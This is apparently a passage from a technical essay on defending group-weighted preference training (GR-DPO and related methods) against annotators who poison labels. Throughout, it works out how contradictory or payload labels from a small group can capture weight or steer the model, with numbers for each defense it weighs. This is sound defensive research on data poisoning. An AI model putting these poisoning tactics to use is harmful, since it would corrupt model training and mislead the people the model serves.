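A simpler limit is a fixed cap on every weight. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (Hu, Ho and Yu, 2026) adds one to MGDA, a general method for training a model on several objectives at once, such as the losses of different clients in federated learning. MGDA looks for the step that most helps the objective that improves least. Capped MGDA looks for the step with the largest average improvement across several of the objectives that improve least. With a cap of 0.2, the average is over five objectives.

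The test used CIFAR-10 photographs and ten clients, each with 2,000 images from a limited mix of classes. In every round, an attacker picked one client at random and submitted the reverse of its gradient with a little noise added. MGDA put nearly half of the weight on each of the two opposite gradients, which left almost no update.

| Method | Average client accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attacker | 54.1% |
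| MGDA, attacked | 21.1% |
| Capped MGDA with a cap of 0.1, attacked | 51.5% |

The cap didn't reduce accuracy when there was no attacker, and lower caps gave better results under attack. Including the cap in MGDA's weight calculation worked better than clipping the weights afterward. However, the best results came from nearly switching off the adaptive weights. With 11 gradients, equal weights would be about 0.09 each, so a cap of 0.1 leaves the method close to plain averaging. The published comparison doesn't include plain averaging under the same attack, so it can't show whether the remaining adaptivity helped.

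A cap should also keep self-contradictory preferences from stopping MGDA at the reference policy. With five groups and a cap of 0.3, the honest groups would keep at least 70% of the weight.

The cap can't be lower than each group's equal share, though, because the weights have to sum to 1. With five groups, the lowest possible cap is 0.2, which still gives the 50-pair group a leverage of 40. An attacker who controlled several small groups could also reach the cap in each of them. TPO's radius prevents this because it limits the total weight that groups can gain.

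### Limiting the multiplier on each pair

Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026), in *STaR-DRO*, limit how much more a pair can count than it would in ordinary training. They calculate adaptive group weights in the background and convert each one into a multiplier. With G groups,

multiplier = 1 + (U - 1) × [(G × weight - 1) / (G - 1)]^0.75

where U is the highest multiplier allowed, between 10 and 30 in their experiments. A group at or below equal weight has a multiplier of 1, so the rule never directly reduces a group's weight. With five groups and a U of 10, a background weight of 0.5 gives a multiplier of 5.3.

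If the attacker's 50 pairs had the highest multiplier and all other pairs had a multiplier of 1, the attacker's pairs would make up 4.8% of the objective with a U of 10 and 13.1% with a U of 30. This kind of limit restricts mid-sized minorities less than a radius does. A group with 10% of the data could reach 53% of the objective with a U of 10, slightly more than the minority in the 90–10 example needs.

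The table compares the highest weight each rule allows. The last column shows what a neglected minority could get under the same setting.

| Rule | Group with 0.5% of the data | Leverage of that group | Group with 10% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR-DPO with no limit | 1 | 200 | 1 |
| Cap of 0.3 on each weight | 0.30 | 60 | 0.30 |
| TPO with a radius of 0.1 | 0.105 | 21 | 0.20 |
| One tenth worst-group loss, the rest average loss | 0.105 | 21 | 0.19 |
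| Multipliers of up to 10 | 0.048 | 9.6 | 0.53 |

Every row in the table applies equally to an attacker and an honest group of the same size. If 50 sincere people each contributed one pair and the model served them badly, a multiplier limit of 10 would also hold them to 4.8%. The trainer's choice of limit therefore sets how small a group can be and still get the full benefit of reweighting.

Fodeh and colleagues tested their rule on a different task, extracting types of communication and supporting passages from messages between patients and clinicians. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the rule reduced the average group loss by 21.3% and raised the average F1 score for labels, a measure of accuracy, by 1.08 points. The three smallest Llama models did worse with standard group DRO than with ordinary fine-tuning. The results support using bounded multipliers to help hard groups, but the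 tests didn't include an attacker.

The published algorithm would also hinder an attacker who controls only a small group. A group gains nothing in the background calculation at any step whose batch contains none of its examples, and the algorithm has no equivalent of GR-DPO's factor N / N_g to compensate. Fodeh and colleagues used batches of three examples per device. At that size, a group with 0.5% of the data would appear in about 1.5% of batches and a group with 25% in about 58%, so the small group would fall behind even if its loss were much higher. Small honest groups would fall behind too. To help them, a trainer would have to use much larger batches or restore the factor, and either change would also help the attacker.

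### Weighting by excess loss

A trainer could instead weight groups by excess loss, which is a group's loss minus the lowest loss achievable on its data. Agarwal and Zhang call this quantity regret and proposed minimizing the worst group's regret for problems like their coin-flip example. Minimizing the worst group's loss gave a prediction of 0.6 in that example, but minimizing the worst group's regret selects 0.3 over 0.6. A prediction of 0.3 has zero regret for the constant group and 0.03 for the coin flips, while the highest regret for a prediction of 0.6 is 0.21.

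The same change removes most of the benefit an attacker gets from self-contradictory labels. Suppose the attacker's group has a loss and a floor both equal to 0.69, while a neglected honest group has a loss of 0.45 and a floor of 0.30. Three other groups each have a loss of 0.40 and a floor of 0.35. All five start with equal weights, the step size is 0.01, and the losses stay fixed for 1,000 full updates.

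| Group | Loss | Floor | Excess loss | Final weight using loss | Final weight using excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Neglected honest group | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Each of the other three | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The attacker's excess loss is zero only if the model is neutral on the attacker's pairs. If the attacker uses the same prompts as the honest groups and the model can't tell the groups apart, the attack still has some effect. Suppose the honest groups all prefer response A and the attacker's labels split evenly. The honest excess loss is log(1 + exp(-m)), where m is the margin for A, and the attacker's excess loss is the same amount plus m/2 - log 2. The two are equal when m is 2 × log 2, or 1.39, so training produces an 80% preference for A. That is much better than the 50% that raw loss would produce,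 but training on the honest labels alone would produce a preference close to 100%.

The loss floor must also be specific to each group. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) chooses how much text from each source to use in pretraining a language model. It uses a more convenient baseline, the loss of a reference model trained on an ordinary mix, and runs group DRO on the amount by which a second model's loss exceeds it. This would give a self-contradictory group little or no weight, because the reference model can't fit the group's labels either.

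But if a preference trainer used ordinary DPO as the baseline, neglected minorities could also lose their protection. In the 90–10 example, ordinary DPO leaves the minority with a loss of 2.30, so a model that neglects the minority just as much has zero excess loss on it. No policy can lower both groups' losses at once, so minimizing the worst excess loss would reproduce ordinary DPO. The minority's own floor is zero because its labels all agree, so subtracting that floor instead would leave its full loss of 2.30 to attract weight.

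### Consistent labels under excess loss

An attacker can respond by replacing contradictory labels with consistent ones that oppose the honest groups' preferences. The floor for these labels is zero, so their whole loss counts as excess until the model learns them. If the honest groups label the same prompts and the prompts don't name the group, the model can't fit both sets of labels. The attacker's group then ends up with half of the weight, as it would under GR-DPO, and the model becomes indifferent between the two responses.

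Excess loss can even make steering easier. Under raw loss, once the model has learned an attacker's payload, the attacker soon has a lower loss than honest groups with noisy labels, so the attacker's weight falls. Subtracting the floors removes this disadvantage. The next table uses the earlier example of a rare topic, in which about 100 honest pairs oppose the attacker's payload. The model has already reached the honest groups' floor of 0.40 on their other pairs. The table shows how often the model ends up preferring the payload response if the attacker submits either 50 payload pairs, or 10 payload pairs and 40 contradictory pairs on separate prompts.

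| Weighting rule | 50 payload pairs | 40 contradictory and 10 payload pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 33% | 9% |
| Raw loss, no limit | 67% | nearly 100% |
| Raw loss, radius of 0.1 | 67% | 70% |
| Raw loss, radius of 0.01 | 60% | 23% |
| Excess loss, no limit | 97% | 89% |
| Excess loss, radius of 0.1 | 92% | 70% |
| Excess loss, radius of 0.01 | 60% | 23% |

With no limit on the weights, switching to excess loss raises the payload response for 50 payload pairs from 67% to 97%. The attacker's group settles at a weight of 0.22, compared with 0.02 under raw loss. Contradictory pairs now waste the attacker's labels, but the attacker no longer needs them. Only the smallest radius keeps the payload response near or below 60% in both cases, by limiting any group of 50 pairs to three times its ordinary influence.

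The 97% is not a fault in the rule. Reweighting is meant to serve people with unusual preferences, and the rule would do the same for 50 sincere people who had one on a topic that few others care about. Excess loss therefore defends well against attackers who want to take weight from others, but not against those who want to steer the model.

### Estimating the floor of a small group

No one knows a group's loss floor in advance, so the trainer would have to estimate it, for example by training a separate model on that group alone. With 50 pairs, an estimate that is too high or too low causes problems.

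A model can memorize 50 labels, so if the trainer used the model's training loss as the floor, the estimate would be close to zero for every group, including one with random labels. Subtracting that floor would leave the attacker's excess loss at 0.69. Testing the separate model on held-out pairs avoids this, because no model can predict random labels. But a model trained on a few dozen pairs will also predict an honest group's preferences poorly, so the estimated floor will be too high and the group will seem better served than it is. This error would affect small groups most.

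Sampling noise also affects the estimate of excess loss. In the example of the neglected honest group, a floor of 0.30 corresponds to about 91% of labels following the prevailing view. The current model, with a loss of 0.45, gives that view a probability of about 68%. If the trainer compared the current model with the best possible one on the same 50 held-out pairs, the estimated excess loss of 0.15 would have a standard error of about 0.06. With ten pairs, the standard error would be 0.14, almost as large as the excess loss itself. This assumes that all the pairs are equally contentious and that the trainer already has the best model for the group, so the real uncertainty would be larger.

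The trainer also has to measure the current loss and the floor on the same kind of data, either training or held-out. If the trainer subtracted a training floor from a held-out loss, the weighting rule would permanently favor a group with contradictory labels. With a held-out floor and a training loss, any group whose labels the model had memorized would look well served, even if its members got poor answers to new prompts.

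Held-out data for both is the safest choice, but it doesn't bring a contradictory group's excess loss to zero. Such a group would have a held-out loss of 0.78 to 0.84 if the model applied other people's preferences to its prompts, at the margins Jiang and colleagues measured on human preferences. That is 0.09 to 0.15 above its floor, about the same excess as the neglected honest group has in the example.

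A trainer could avoid setting aside many pairs by using the loss from the first pass through the data, since GR-DPO measures the loss on each pair before training on it. To estimate the floor, the trainer could split the 50 pairs into five parts and test each part with a model trained on the other four. All 50 pairs would then contribute to both estimates, though each floor model would learn from only 40. The trainer would have to keep copies of the same pair together.

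### Forgetting old losses

GR-DPO's weights depend on all of a group's past losses, which is why a lead of 0.08 can eventually give an attacker most of the weight. Letting the influence of old losses fade limits the effect of a constant lead. If that influence shrinks by 1% with every full update, the rule has a memory of about 100 updates. With a step size of 0.01, a self-contradictory group with a lead of 0.29 would then level off at a weight of 0.25. With a memory of 1,000 updates it would level off at 0.82, and with unlimited memory it would approach 1. As with the other limits, an honest group with the same lead would get the same weight.

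A shorter memory also limits the weight that a group can keep from opposed labels that the model eventually learns. Suppose such a group's loss is 1.0 higher than the others' for 100 updates, until the model learns to associate the group's name with its preferences. With unlimited memory, its weight rises from 0.20 to 0.40. Under raw loss, honest groups with a loss of 0.40 would then regain the weight in about 250 updates. Under excess loss, the weights would stop changing once every group had reached its floor. With a memory of 100 updates, the group's weight would peak at 0.32 and fall to 0.24 within another 100 updates under either signal. A trainer that uses excess loss should therefore limit the memory, or an attacker could keep weight gained early in training until the end.

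If the memory is too short, the weights of small groups become unstable. Training draws a pair from the 50-pair group on average once every 200 steps. With a memory of 100 steps, about 86% of the effect of one draw would be gone by the next, so the weight would repeatedly jump and collapse. Fodeh and colleagues avoid this by keeping a moving average of each group's loss and leaving it unchanged when a batch contains none of the group's examples. But their background weights still accumulate from step to step, so old losses keep some influence. A trainer could remove that influence by calculating the weights from the moving averages alone at each step.

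If the weights decay over time, the values they return to matter as much as how quickly they return. With a return to equal weights, the 50-pair group goes back to 0.20 and keeps its 40-fold leverage with no effort from the attacker. Its weight falls to 0.005 if the weights instead return to each group's share of the data. But an honest group of the same size would then have no more influence than in ordinary DPO, except while the model was performing poorly for it.

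## Defenses that check the data and the groups

Limiting group weights reduces the damage from bad labels without identifying them. A trainer could also use a loss that tolerates wrong labels, check a group's annotators before giving the group extra weight, or separate the groups so that each one's data mainly affects its own answers. Researchers have tested tolerant losses against flipped labels spread across a dataset. None of the tests below includes an attacker who exploits group weights, so the estimates for that case come from the earlier toy model.

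### Losses that expect wrong labels

Two common variants of DPO deal with noisy labels in different ways. rDPO assumes that each label is wrong with a known probability e, independently of the others, and replaces the loss on a pair with

[(1 - e) × loss on the submitted label - e × loss on the opposite label] / (1 - 2e)

If the assumption holds, the rDPO loss equals, on average, the loss on the correct labels. rDPO adds a constant pull of e / (1 - 2e) toward every submitted label to ordinary DPO's pull, which makes up for the signal lost to random errors. When e is 0.3, the extra pull is 0.75, while ordinary DPO's is at most 1. rDPO also amplifies an attacker's false labels if they all point the same way.

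Dr. DPO gives less weight to pairs with a high loss, whereas GR-DPO gives more weight to groups with a high loss. At a temperature of 1, a pair's weight is proportional to the probability the model gives its label. In the earlier example of 90 majority labels and 10 minority ones, a model that minimizes Dr. DPO's objective never prefers the minority's response, while one that minimizes the ordinary DPO objective prefers it 10% of the time.

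Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, propose a defense called Trim-K for models in which training changes only the last layer. Because each flip's effect on the gradient is fixed in such models, the trainer can calculate how much harm it could do without knowing which labels are false. Trim-K deletes the K pairs with the largest possible shifts, where K is an upper limit on the number of flips. For any attack within that limit, the error in the gradient is at most the error from deleting good data plus

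K × largest remaining shift / (N - K)

They tested it on 160,000 comparisons from Reddit with 30% of the labels flipped, which they describe as a severe stress test. The table shows how far each trained model is from one trained by ordinary DPO on clean labels, measured by KL divergence over 100 candidate responses per prompt. Zero means the two models are identical.

| Method | Random flips | Flips on the highest-impact pairs | Flips toward a target policy |
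|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO, told the true flip rate | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| DPO with a penalty on parameter changes | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with the same penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

rDPO was the best method against random flips, but both it and Dr. DPO did far worse than no defense against the targeted attack. Trim-K worked very well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs it deletes. In the targeted attack it deleted only 42% of the flipped pairs and did slightly worse than ordinary DPO. Most of the protection there came from the penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, and trimming added a little more.

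With no attack, the penalty moved the model 0.069 away from clean DPO. In smaller tests on three datasets, the penalized methods beat ordinary DPO at flip rates of 20% and 30% but did worse at 5%. The attacker in the running example controls only 0.5% of the data, well below the flip rates at which the penalty helped.

### A flip budget when every flip is in one group

A budget for the whole dataset gives little protection against an attacker who controls one small group. In the running example, the right budget is 50 flips, but if the attacker's pairs are typical, Trim-K will probably delete 50 honest pairs and none of the attacker's. Under ordinary DPO, the guarantee still limits the surviving flips' effect on the gradient to about 0.5% of the largest remaining shift. With a group weight of 0.2, the same flips can move the gradient by 20% of that shift, 40 times as much.

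The trainer could correct the calculation by multiplying each pair's possible shift by its leverage. But under equal group weights, a pair in the 50-pair group has about 50 times the leverage of a pair in any other group. Unless the responses differ enormously in their features, the 50 pairs with the highest impact will all come from that group, and Trim-K will delete the entire group whether its members are hostile or sincere.

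A separate deletion budget for each group works only if most of the group's labels are honest. If ten of the 50 labels are false, the trainer can delete the ten highest-impact pairs, a fifth of the group's data, but if all 50 are false, it would have to delete the whole group. Trimming also doesn't help against self-contradictory labels, because both copies of a pair have the same possible shift, and deleting some pairs leaves the rest as evenly split as before.

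### Tolerant losses and the attacker's lead

A noise-tolerant loss can make the attack on group weights stronger. rDPO and Dr. DPO both treat an honest group's minority labels as probable errors, which reduces the lowest loss that group can reach. Neither method does this for a group whose labels split evenly. With rDPO, the correction cancels out when the two labels are equally common. With Dr. DPO, the average probability given to the labels is one half, whatever the model prefers.

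*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more cautious method, DPO-PRO. It assumes that the true split of opinion on a pair is somewhat less favorable to the model's current preference than the observed votes suggest. The adjustment grows with a robustness setting and is large when the votes are divided, so the model learns to be less confident about contested pairs.

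The table compares an attacker whose labels split evenly with honest groups whose labels split 75–25. It assumes that the trainer calculates each loss within each group and sets the weights from the result, as in the five-group model with a step size of 0.01.

| Loss | Attacker's floor | Honest floor | Updates until the attacker has half the weight | How often the model prefers the honest groups' prevailing view |
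|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1,060 | 75% |
| rDPO, assuming 10% errors | 0.69 | 0.48 | 660 | 81% |
| Dr. DPO, temperature of 1 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 340 | nearly 100% |
| DPO-PRO, robustness setting of 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 5,400 | 61% |

DPO-PRO slows the attack by making every honest group appear almost as hard to fit as the attacker's. It also weakens what the model learns from honest groups with real internal disagreement, while rDPO and Dr. DPO push the model toward the majority preference in each group. In rDPO, whoever sets the assumed error rate decides how much of a group's dissent to treat as a mistake.

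An attacker can respond to DPO-PRO by making the payload labels consistent, because the method doesn't reduce confidence when the votes agree. The method also requires several votes or a numerical score for each pair, and with one label per pair it is identical to ordinary DPO.

DPO-PRO's measured benefits are mixed. On UltraFeedback, when 30% of the preferences were reversed, a reward model preferred DPO-PRO's answers to the dataset's chosen ones 27.0% to 27.8% of the time, compared with 28.2% for ordinary DPO. When 60% were reversed, DPO-PRO's best setting scored 24.1% and ordinary DPO scored 21.8%. Most of the preferences are wrong at that rate, so learning less from them helps. In a separate task on designing rewards for a public health program, DPO-PRO won 63.9% of comparisons at 30% noise, and ordinary DPO won 45.0%. With clean data, DPO-PRO won 35.3% and ordinary DPO won 55.0%.

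*PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reweights individual tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes. It ranks all the tokens in a batch by the probability the model assigns them, then compares the ranks of the winner's and loser's tokens at each position. If the loser's token ranks much higher, PORT treats the label as suspect and gives that position less weight. With the published settings, weights can range only from about 1.1 to 2.0, so PORT never comes close to ignoring a pair.

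On Anthropic-HH, as random flips rose from 20% to 40%, the share of safe answers fell from 56% to 53% for models trained with PORT and from 45% to 38% for models trained with ordinary DPO. When flips were more common on close comparisons, at an overall rate of 40%, PORT scored 49%, Dr. DPO 44% and ordinary DPO 38%. On AlpacaFarm, an instruction-following benchmark, with 30% random flips, Llama 2 7B trained with PORT won 67.6% of comparisons. It won 62.1% when trained with rDPO and 56.8% with ordinary DPO.

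None of these flips came from an attacker. For uniform random flips, the proof that PORT helps requires a flip rate above the average probability that the model gives to the wrong label. That probability is 50% at the start of training and would still be roughly 40% at the margins Jiang and colleagues measured after one epoch. Under PORT, two copies of a pair with opposite labels also no longer cancel exactly, because the token weights depend on which response the label favors. The remainder pushes the model toward tokens to which it already gives high probability, which could bring the loss below 0.69. The trainer could keep this side effect out of the group weights by computing them from the ordinary DPO loss.

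### Asking the same question twice

The trainer can ask annotators to judge the same pair twice, some days apart, and count how often their choices reverse. The loss can't provide this information. The check compares each annotator only with themselves, so a group whose members sincerely disagree with each other can still pass.

Someone who clicks at random reverses their choice on a repeated pair half of the time. Suppose a careful annotator does so a quarter of the time. The table shows how well different numbers of repeated pairs distinguish the two.

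| Repeated pairs | Reversals needed to fail | Careful annotators who fail | Random clickers who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 22% | 17% |
| 20 | 8 | 10% | 13% |
| 40 | 15 | 5% | 4% |
| 80 | 30 | about 1% | about 1% |

About 40 repeated pairs are therefore enough to keep both kinds of error near 5%. For one person, that is more than half of what the median annotator in *Community Alignment* contributed in total. The trainer could instead pool the results for a group, with five annotators answering eight repeats each. Even so, a group of 50 pairs would need almost as many repeated labels as original ones.

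A 25% reversal rate may also be optimistic. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat 75 comparisons of chatbot responses after three days. They chose the same side 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Some of the changed answers may have been "about the same" rather than the other response.

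If honest annotators normally reverse 32% of their choices, a cutoff of 15 in 40 would fail more than a quarter of them, and the trainer would need about 80 repeated pairs to keep both errors near 5%. For slight preferences, which were reversed 41% of the time, the trainer would need about 360. The repeated pairs should therefore be ones on which the annotator expressed a strong preference, and they should differ in ways people could plausibly care about. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone had scored an identical exchange very differently, and judged that 25 of them, such as routine greetings, offered no plausible basis for a stable preference.

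Screening annotators for consistency can also change which opinions remain. In the PluriHarms dataset, more consistent annotators tended to rate content as more harmful. Removing the less consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a trained model.

An attacker can pass this test with two accounts, one that always prefers response A and one that always prefers response B. Each account answers every repeat the same way, but their combined labels split evenly, so the group's loss stays at 0.69. Repeated questions can identify random clicking, but they can't distinguish staged disagreement from real disagreement.

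### Circular preferences

A group can reach the same loss floor without labeling any pair twice, so a check for duplicate pairs would miss it. Suppose the group submits three labels for one prompt, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. DPO implicitly gives each response a single reward, so the three margins must sum to zero. The average loss is then lowest, at 0.69, when all three margins are zero.

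The trainer could look for such circles in each annotator's answers. Random answers to the three comparisons form a circle a quarter of the time. If a careful annotator has a definite ranking but makes independent mistakes, circles occur half as often as reversals, so a 25% reversal rate implies circles 12.5% of the time. Telling such an annotator from a random one with error rates near 5% takes about 100 separate sets of three comparisons. Circles are therefore less efficient evidence than repeats, but they are harder for an annotator to recognize as a test, and each comparison adds new training data.

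The test has to apply to individuals, because a trainer who checked only a group's combined labels could reject sincere people. Suppose three people rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each person is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Although each comparison has a two-thirds majority, no model can get the group's loss on these comparisons below 0.69.

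### Who belongs to a group, and how large it must be

Many quality checks compare annotators with each other, which is risky when disagreement is legitimate. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three such methods on two datasets with known spammers: safety ratings by 123 people and a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers. The methods often removed people who disagreed rather than spammers. They worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of annotators, although 15% and 19% of the annotators in the two datasets were spammers. On the survey, no method classified people more accurately than treating everyone as honest.

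Most real spammers gave answers much like everyone else's. The few who stood out were unusually repetitive, but most of the methods were better at finding random answers. An attacker whose accounts give steady, plausible answers would therefore be hard to find with these methods. EPIc caused similar harm to real minorities when it filtered images.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) avoids part of this problem by estimating a separate correct answer for each declared group. In simulations with an 80% majority and a 20% minority, its estimates of annotators' reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a standard method that assumes one answer for everyone. But NUTMEG still assumes a single correct answer within each group, so it would rate a sincerely divided group as unreliable and a group of hostile accounts that all submitted the same payload labels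 as highly reliable. It was also less accurate for the minority, mainly because it had fewer labels from them.

A minimum group size makes the attack harder by limiting the leverage of small groups. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs split into five equally weighted groups, a group of 50 pairs has a leverage of 40. Requiring at least 500 pairs per group would limit leverage to at most 4. However, eight people working at *Community Alignment*'s median rate could supply 500 pairs, so each group should also have a minimum number of people.

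A larger group with mostly honest members would also dilute the attacker's labels. If contradictory pairs made up a fifth of a group whose other labels split 75–25, the group's lead over similar honest groups would be 0.03 instead of 0.13. The group would need about 5,300 updates to get half the weight, five times as many as a fully hostile group.

The minimum also determines which honest groups get any protection. The trainer could merge groups below the minimum into an "other" category, but its members may have little in common. Their disagreements would raise the lowest loss that any model could reach on the category, so the reweighting would give it extra weight that couldn't make the model serve them better.

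Verifying membership can stop outsiders from inventing a group or filling one with false accounts, but not real members who are paid to submit false labels, or a business customer who legitimately controls all the data under its own account. Verification would be hardest on people who have reason to hide a religion, an illness or a political affiliation. They might declare no group at all, which would leave their group smaller and easier for an attacker to dominate.

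### Trusted samples and weight alerts

The trainer could check more directly by independently recruiting verified members and having them label some of the same pairs. If 75% of honest labels follow the group's prevailing view, an honest submitted label will match a trusted one 62.5% of the time, while evenly split labels will match 50% of the time. Telling these rates apart takes about 170 comparisons at the same 5% error rates. If the attacker's labels always oppose the prevailing view, they match only 25% of the time, and about 20 comparisons are enough if the trusted sample covers the payload's topic.

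A trainer who can collect 170 trusted labels for a group that submitted 50 might do better to train on the trusted labels. For larger groups, a sample of trusted labels can show whether a high loss reflects real disagreement. If the trusted members are split evenly, the lowest loss the group can reach is 0.69, and giving the group more weight won't lower it.

The trainer could also calculate group weights from trusted labels alone, so that an attacker's contradictory labels no longer raise the measured loss directly. But this defense could backfire if the extra weight still went to the attacker's training pairs. Payload labels that moved the model away from what real members want would raise the loss on the trusted sample, and the rule would then give the payload labels more weight. The extra weight therefore has to go to the trusted labels.

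An alert could catch an attack during training if it were triggered whenever a group's weight climbs but its held-out loss doesn't fall. With a lead of 0.13, the attacker's weight in the five-group model would double from 0.2 to 0.4 after about 750 updates. Each honest group would still have a weight of 0.15, so there would be time to intervene.

The held-out loss is the weak part of this alert. If the trainer held out 10% of a 50-pair group, the loss would depend on only five pairs. By the same reasoning as the earlier estimate, an improvement of 0.15 would have a standard error of about 0.2, too large to tell whether the model was serving the group better. The trainer would have to hold out more of the group's data or use the loss from the first pass through that data.

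An attacker could also mix in some labels that the model can learn. If 10% of the group's pairs were learnable, its loss would fall from 0.69 to 0.62, enough to look like progress, but would still be 0.06 higher than the loss of honest groups with 75–25 splits. An honest group that was evenly divided would trigger the alert, so a sensible response would be to stop the group's weight from rising and read its labels before removing anyone. Freezing the weight at 0.4 would still leave an attacker with a leverage of 80, so the trainer would also need to lower it during the review, for example to a weight cap.

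### Keeping each group's data separate

Training a separate adapter for each declared group could make much of this screening less important. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters added to a model whose original parameters stay fixed. If each adapter is trained only on its own group's pairs, the groups no longer compete for weight. The attacker's adapter would learn nothing from contradictory labels, and those labels would not affect the other adapters.

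A payload would still reach everyone who received the adapter for the attacker's group, including honest people who had declared that group. As with Ditto's personal models, small honest groups would have the least data to train on. If members of a group disagreed, its adapter would learn no preference between the sides or follow the larger one. If the trainer also kept improving a shared model with GR-DPO, the original attack would still work on that model.

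Another approach is to keep one shared model and make the groups' training signals comparable. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, modify a reinforcement-learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and scores each against the others. (The "group" in the original method's name is this set of responses, not a group of people.) Their version, P-GRPO, scores a response against the rewards previously recorded for the user's own preference group:

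score = (reward - group's past average reward) / group's past spread of rewards

In a test of film recommendations, P-GRPO chose the right film 75.7% of the time, compared with 71.9% for the original method. The gap between the best- and worst-served groups was slightly smaller, at 11.3 points instead of 12.5. The gain disappeared when the researchers assigned people to groups at random.

P-GRPO doesn't raise a group's weight when its loss is high, so an attacker has no adaptive weight to exploit. Shifting or scaling all of a group's rewards wouldn't change the scores. A group's influence depends mainly on how many prompts it supplies, so a small, badly served group gets no extra help. If the trainer protected small groups by giving every group an equal share of prompts, an attacker could benefit again by submitting contradictory labels. These would produce a reward model that barely distinguished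 between responses, and dividing by the tiny spread in its rewards would amplify the remaining noise until it was as strong as other groups' preferences.

These effects are untested. The experiments had no attacker, and their rewards came from correct answers and similarity to reference texts rather than from preference labels.

P-GRPO also keeps only one average and one spread for each group. If half of a group wants short answers and half wants long ones, a reward learned from their combined labels may favor neither. Splitting the group can help, but only if each part has enough data. In the film test, the gap between the best- and worst-served groups was smallest with about 20 groups, and performance declined when the groups were very small.

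The people in these experiments didn't choose their groups. The researchers used an algorithm to cluster users by age, gender and occupation in the film test, and grouped reviews by star rating in a test on book reviews. Wang and colleagues recommend letting users see their group, change it or opt out of personalization. This would help people the algorithm misclassified, but letting users change groups would also let an attacker choose which one to join. If the groups were completely separated, most of the harm would then fall on the honest members of the group the attacker chose.
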